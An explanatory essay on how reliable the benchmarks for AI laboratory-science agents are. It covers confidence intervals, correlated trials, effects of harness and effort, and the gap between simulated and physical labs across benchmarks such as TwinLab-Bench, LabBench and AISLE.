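Even with a correct answer key, a score comes from a limited number of attempts, so luck accounts for part of it. In Autonomous Science Bench, GPT-6 Astra passed 13 of 18 trials and Claude Opus 5.5 passed 12. A 95% Wilson interval gives the range of underlying pass rates that fit such a result reasonably well. For an observed pass rate $\hat p$ in $n$ trials, with $z = 1.96$, its two ends are

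$$\frac{\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}$$

For Astra, $\hat p$ is 13/18 = 0.722, and the formula gives (0.829 ± 0.233)/1.213, or about 49% to 88%. Opus gets about 44% to 84%. The ranges overlap almost completely, so the trials don't justify ranking one agent above the other. If the true rates were 72% and 67%, a tester would need about 1,100 independent trials of each agent to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Claude Haiku 4.5 failed all 18 trials, but its range still extends up to 18%.

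### Repeated trials and shared tasks

These intervals are still too narrow, because they treat the 18 trials as independent when they are really three attempts at each of six campaigns. An agent that fails a campaign once will probably fail it again. Wen and Liu report that Opus passed every trial on two campaigns and none on the biosensor campaign, which means it must have passed exactly two of three on each of the others. If an agent makes $m$ attempts at each task, and the results of attempts at the same task have a correlation of $\rho$, then $n$ trials are worth about

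$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. Opus's results suggest a $\rho$ of roughly one third, so its 18 trials are worth about 11, and its interval widens to 38–87%. Six campaigns are too few to estimate $\rho$ well. In the worst case, where every attempt at a campaign ends the same way, 18 trials would be worth only six.

The wider interval is the right one for estimating how Opus would do on a new campaign. Running each of the six campaigns another ten times would hardly narrow it, but adding new campaigns would. The interval also assumes that the new campaign resembles the old ones, which no formula can guarantee.

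Testing agents on the same tasks makes them easier to tell apart, because a hard task lowers both scores and so doesn't favor either agent. On the same 80 worlds in *Unsatz*, Astra solved 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 solved 38. Their results differed on only 14 worlds, of which Astra solved 12. Equally good agents would split 14 such worlds at least this unevenly only 1.3% of the time. If each had instead attempted its own random set of 80, equally good agents would have scores at least this far apart about 11% of the time.

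On TwinLab-Bench, a benchmark of 52 tasks in which a second AI agent plays the role of the laboratory, leads of less than 10 points out of 100 were rarely statistically significant. Wan and Zhu compared 17 combinations of model and reasoning effort on the same tasks, which gave 136 pairs. The difference in average score was significant in 66 of the 75 pairs that were at least 10 points apart, but in only two of the 61 closer pairs.

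They ran most of the models only once. The two that they ran three times show how risky that is:

| Average score | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-flash | 15.9 | 21.4 | 21.9 |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | 18.0 | 13.1 | 11.0 |

A tester who stopped after the first run would have picked the wrong model, though MiMo's first run also used an earlier version of the rules. Scores for a subset of tasks are even less reliable. On TwinLab-Bench's five troubleshooting tasks, GPT-6.1 Sol scored 60 and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 40, but a single task could account for that 20-point gap.

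### Harness, effort and price

A benchmark score reflects both the model and its harness. Ríos-García and colleagues attributed very little of the variation in their results to the harness, but their two harnesses were nearly identical. In *SciWorkBench*, Zhang, Han and colleagues (2026) ran four models in two commercial coding agents that differ much more from each other. The benchmark's 98 tasks give the agent real experimental data to analyse, so it is a static test.

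| | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 47.0 | 32.9 |
| Kimi K3 | 47.4 | 40.8 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 22.1 | 37.6 |
| Seed2.1 Pro | 32.0 | 37.6 |

GLM beats Gemini by 25 points in Claude Code and loses to it by 5 in Codex. Neither harness is better in general, so a tester can't correct for the harness by adjusting scores by a fixed amount.

The effort setting, which controls how much a model reasons before it acts, can matter as much as the choice of model. These are some of the results from TwinLab-Bench:

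| Model and effort | Score | Cost of running all 52 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2, high | 45.0 | $424 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, high | 40.2 | $141 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, medium | 30.9 | $93 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, high | 31.7 | $46 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, low | 26.1 | $23 |
| GPT-6 Astra, high | 30.7 | $309 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, high | 28.7 | $60 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, medium | 16.5 | $29 |

At medium effort, Opus's score drops from well above GPT-6.1 Sol's to about the same level. Astra cost nearly seven times as much as Sol for a similar score. A laboratory might reasonably prefer the cheaper model, but if each experiment costs thousands of dollars, the model's price hardly matters, and even slightly better choices by the model could save enough to cover the difference.

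Scores also go out of date quickly. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced BioBasicsBench, a static test in which agents interpret raw data from 100 routine laboratory tasks. According to the Chinese news article *AI科学家的最后一关* (DeepTech深科技, 2026), GPT-5.6 Sol earned 43.8% of the points and the newer GPT-6 Astra earned 66.7%. A score from 2025 can show that a task was hard for agents then, but checking whether it is still hard requires rerunning the test with newer agents.

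### What simulated and replayed laboratories leave out

Designers of simulated laboratories often acknowledge how these differ from real ones. The British research funding agency ARIA (2026) describes the settings of its benchmark as "virtual worlds, not real wet labs". A wet lab is one where people handle real chemicals or biological samples. Some recent benchmarks, though, include parts of laboratory work that earlier ones left out.

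| Part of laboratory research | How far benchmarks include it |
|---|---|
| Choosing the question | Hardly at all. *TruthInsightBench* leaves the findings open but supplies the data |
| Building the apparatus | Agents may operate instruments, but somebody else has built them |
| Procedures that fail | TwinLab-Bench has five troubleshooting tasks |
| Unplanned observations | TwinLab-Bench includes oddities that real laboratories recorded |
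| Results outside the recorded table | TwinLab-Bench calculates them for conditions close to the recorded ones |
| Delay | SlowLab makes agents wait 180 days for a crop |

TwinLab-Bench covers the most rows of the table. In 37 of its 52 tasks, the agent reviews a laboratory's conclusions and decides how to test them. The agent can build its own experiments from more than 100 types of action, and it can use up a scarce sample that it needs later. In some tasks, the correct answer is that the budget is too small to settle the question, which SciGym doesn't allow as an answer.

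In one troubleshooting case, a test for sugar in oysters reads about 30% too low because the pipette delivers only about 70% of the intended amount when transferring one microlitre of the sample. Claude Opus 5.5 checked the pipettes with water, found nothing wrong and ruled them out. The check was sensible, but the model never tested the one-microlitre sample transfer, where the fault occurred.

Wan and Zhu examined 16 Opus runs that scored zero and traced 12 of them to a bad experimental decision. In seven of those 12, the agent accepted an explanation without running a test that could have ruled it out. Only eight of the agent's 21 failed runs had used at least 90% of the budget, and doubling the budget turned only two failures into passes.

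The unexpected results in the benchmark still come from what a laboratory wrote down. About 76% of the results that agents received came from the laboratory's records or from programs calibrated on its data. An agent can't discover, for example, that a sample changed colour overnight if nobody at the original laboratory noticed it.

### LabBench

Gamow Labs, a company that produces data on AI and biological experiments, built *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) to test how well agents choose which experiment to run next, the decision its founders consider most important. The test uses 20 decision points from real records in drug discovery and genomics. (It is different from LAB-Bench, an older set of biology questions.) The agent gets the records that existed at the time, without the laboratory's own interpretation or decision, and has to commit to a next step. Its answer is graded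 on 20 to 22 yes-or-no criteria based on what the laboratory decided.

Five agents attempted each task once, in September 2026 or earlier, each in its developer's own harness:

| | Criteria passed | 95% interval | Median time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 40.8% | 34–48% | 5 minutes |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 40.5% | 33–49% | 35 minutes |
| Grok 4.7 | 29.6% | 23–37% | 14 minutes |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 28.2% | 23–34% | 4.5 minutes |
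| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 18.4% | 13–24% | 13 minutes |

If all 406 criteria were independent, Astra's interval would be only 36–46%, so the published interval seems to account for the criteria coming from just 20 tasks.

The agents were much better at interpreting earlier experiments than at choosing new ones. They passed 47% of the criteria for identifying what something was, such as what a measurement represents, but only 21% of those for choosing, committing or ranking. No agent passed any of the 13 criteria about which experiment should come first. On the 70 criteria for experiment design, Opus passed 9% and the others 3% or less. Astra made 52% of the "core decisions" correctly, but this category covers more than the choice of an experiment.

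In one task, four compounds kill cells, and one of them strongly activates NF-κB, a protein that switches on genes. Nobody has tested whether this activation kills the cells. Four of the five agents designed the right experiment to find out but ranked it second. Reilly and colleagues added one sentence to the task: "Rank first the experiment that could tell a cause from a bystander." Astra then ranked the experiment first and met 15 of the 20 criteria, up from 4.

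They tried such hints on five core decisions that every agent had got wrong. Astra got all five right.

| Task | Score without the hint | Score with the hint |
|---|---|---|
| Next two experiments on the compounds | 20% | 75% |
| Review of a chromosome model | 23% | 64% |
| Finding RNA that may code for proteins | 50% | 82% |
| Comparing DNA patterns across datasets | 35% | 60% |
| Choosing how to prepare DNA for sequencing | 35% | 40% |

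Reilly and colleagues conclude that the models have the necessary knowledge but don't reliably use it. The hints show that these five decisions were possible to get right. But the person who writes a hint already knows the answer, and the hint about causes and bystanders supplies the principle that determines the ranking. Working out which principle applies is a large part of choosing an experiment. Astra also attempted each hinted task only once. Replacing the hint with a neutral sentence such as "Check your ranking again" would help show how much of the gain comes from the hint's content.

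Gamow Labs reworked tasks that a model could solve too easily, so its 20 tasks are harder than a random sample, and the low scores don't mean that agents get most laboratory decisions wrong. Every agent failed the same 182 criteria, and the hints tested only a few of those. Some of the rest may reflect a laboratory's habits or priorities, which another good biologist might not share. Asking outside biologists to work from the same records would help identify such criteria.

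Gamow Labs also has a commercial interest in finding that leading models lack this skill, since it offers to produce more tasks of this kind for partners. Keeping the tasks private protects them from memorisation but makes the criteria harder for outsiders to check.

LabBench tests a single decision and never returns the result of the chosen experiment, whereas an agent working through a full cycle might recover from a poor first choice. Wan and Zhu found some evidence of this when they had Opus write a plan before each run of TwinLab-Bench. Opus earned 87% of the points for key decisions that it had stated in full in the plan, but it still earned 62% for those it hadn't mentioned, so it evidently worked out many of them during the run. Opus also lost points on 11 decisions that it had planned in full. In nine of these cases, it carried out the plan but then misread the results or reported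 them badly.

### Sending requests to a physical laboratory

A few groups now let agents experiment on real equipment. The largest test so far is AI Scientists' Last Exam (AISLE), which the University of New South Wales, the National University of Singapore, EPFL and the University of California, Berkeley announced with other partners in November 2026. Seven models sent requests to two automated laboratories, which ran 4,079 experiments over 46,626 minutes. 机器之心's *AI Scientists「终极大考」，全球首个真实湿实验的Physical AI Verifier来了* (2026) reports that the team took nine months to get the system fully working.

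Most of the optimisation tasks ask for a recipe, such as a mixture of four to eight ingredients that matches a target colour, and allow 12 rounds of experiments. DeepTech深科技 gives these results:

- With four ingredients, 3 of 54 runs in Sydney met the strict standard, while 15 runs did on the corresponding task in Singapore.
- With eight ingredients, none of the 54 runs did.
- When agents had to plan how to transfer thick resins, the success rate fell from 86.9% to 32.9% as the resins got thicker.
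- GPT-5.5 scored 90.74 for optimisation in simulation and 16.46 on the real equipment.
- GPT-5.5 also had the highest overall score, 41.19 out of 100, among the models that completed the physical tests.

The drop from 90.74 to 16.46 is a strong reason not to treat a simulated score as a forecast. It doesn't show how much of the drop is due to the model, because imprecise pipetting could make a strict target unreachable for any method. The difference between Sydney and Singapore also suggests that the equipment matters. A designer could measure its effect by running an ordinary optimisation program on the same machines.

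The number of rounds probably matters too. *A Physical Testbed for Self-Driving Laboratories* (2026) describes a robot that mixes dyes to match a target absorbance spectrum, with either Bayesian optimisation or a language model choosing the mixtures. The robot ran six campaigns of 48 rounds each, in just over 24 hours in total. The average error fell from above 1 unit of optical density to about 0.01. The equipment and target differ from AISLE's, so the results aren't directly comparable, but they show that a closed loop on real equipment can be accurate given enough rounds.

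One AISLE task comes closer to the full cycle, because the agent has to infer a substance's pKa (the pH at which half of the molecules have given up a proton) from spectra measured at different pH levels. The best model succeeded in 12 of 18 runs (Wilson interval 44–84%) and the worst in 2 of 18 (3–33%), so the difference is very unlikely to be luck. Some models failed because they reported the wrong number of pKa values.

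AISLE also tested how agents handle unannounced equipment faults. In 20 runs, the pipettes began delivering the wrong volumes partway through, and the agent got back to its target in 12. Claude retested an old recipe, saw a different result and concluded that the system had changed. But it kept combining data from before and after the change, and recovered only in the last round. Kimi noticed the same kind of mismatch, attributed it to noise and never recovered.

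Gemini, the best model at optimisation on the real equipment, did not recover from a fault in any of its three runs. This result isn't enough to show that it handles faults badly. If all seven models had the same 60% chance of recovering in each of three runs, at least one would fail all three about 37% of the time.

*Semantic Representation for Agentic Self-Play in Automated Laboratories* (2026) describes a design that comes closer still to a physical version of the full cycle. In VERID, a Google Research system, one agent secretly prepares four mixtures of two dyes and another has to work out what they contain. The second agent designs its own experiments, using one 96-well plate, a limited supply of pipette tips and a camera. A separate instrument then measures sealed samples of the mixtures to score the agent's predictions. The system also discovered quirks of the camera and the dyes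 from inconsistencies in its own data. A simulator contains such quirks only if somebody puts them there. VERID is a demonstration and doesn't rank models, but a benchmark could adopt its format.

### Do scores predict success in a laboratory?

There is little direct evidence on whether agents with higher benchmark scores do better in real laboratories. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a survey, reports that in AFMBench, which tests agents on operating an atomic force microscope, skill at answering questions did not reliably carry over to competence in the laboratory. This is a reason to distrust question-answering tests as a guide to laboratory work, but we can't infer from it how well full-cycle benchmarks predict laboratory performance.

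Fang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, write that evidence of AI systems completing the loop from hypothesis to experiment to revised hypothesis is still often anecdotal. Individual successes can't establish a correlation between benchmark scores and laboratory performance, because researchers are more likely to publish them than failures. A proper study would run the same agents on a benchmark and in a laboratory, and report every attempt. It would also need more agents than the seven in AISLE, because with seven a correlation has to reach about 0.75 to be statistically significant.

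Even if agents' benchmark scores correlate strongly with their performance in the laboratory, the scores might not help predict how a particular project will go. Similarly, GPT-6's results on the real version of a SciLaws-Bench problem hardly predicted its results on the simulated version. A benchmark could therefore help a laboratory choose an agent but be nearly useless for deciding whether to trust that agent's answer to one question.

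Success in a laboratory is also hard to score. A-Lab, an automated laboratory at Berkeley, became well known for making new inorganic materials, but in January 2026 its researchers published a correction that revised their claims about how new the materials were and how the syntheses had turned out. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) points out that an agent can also follow a correct procedure and get a real measurement, then attach an explanation that the measurement doesn't support. The equipment can't detect this, so a physical test still needs held-out predictions or further experiments to check the explanation.

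Wen and Liu plan to connect Autonomous Science Bench to a physical laboratory, which won't have enough capacity to test every agent in full. They propose to use each agent's pass rate on replayed data as a lightly weighted initial estimate, then update that estimate as physical results arrive. Agents that look likely to succeed would get a full set of experiments, and the remaining capacity would go wherever it best helps identify the strongest agent. They have not yet tried this scheme. If they do, it could provide replayed and physical results for the same agents on the same campaigns, although agents that did badly early would have fewer complete physical trials.
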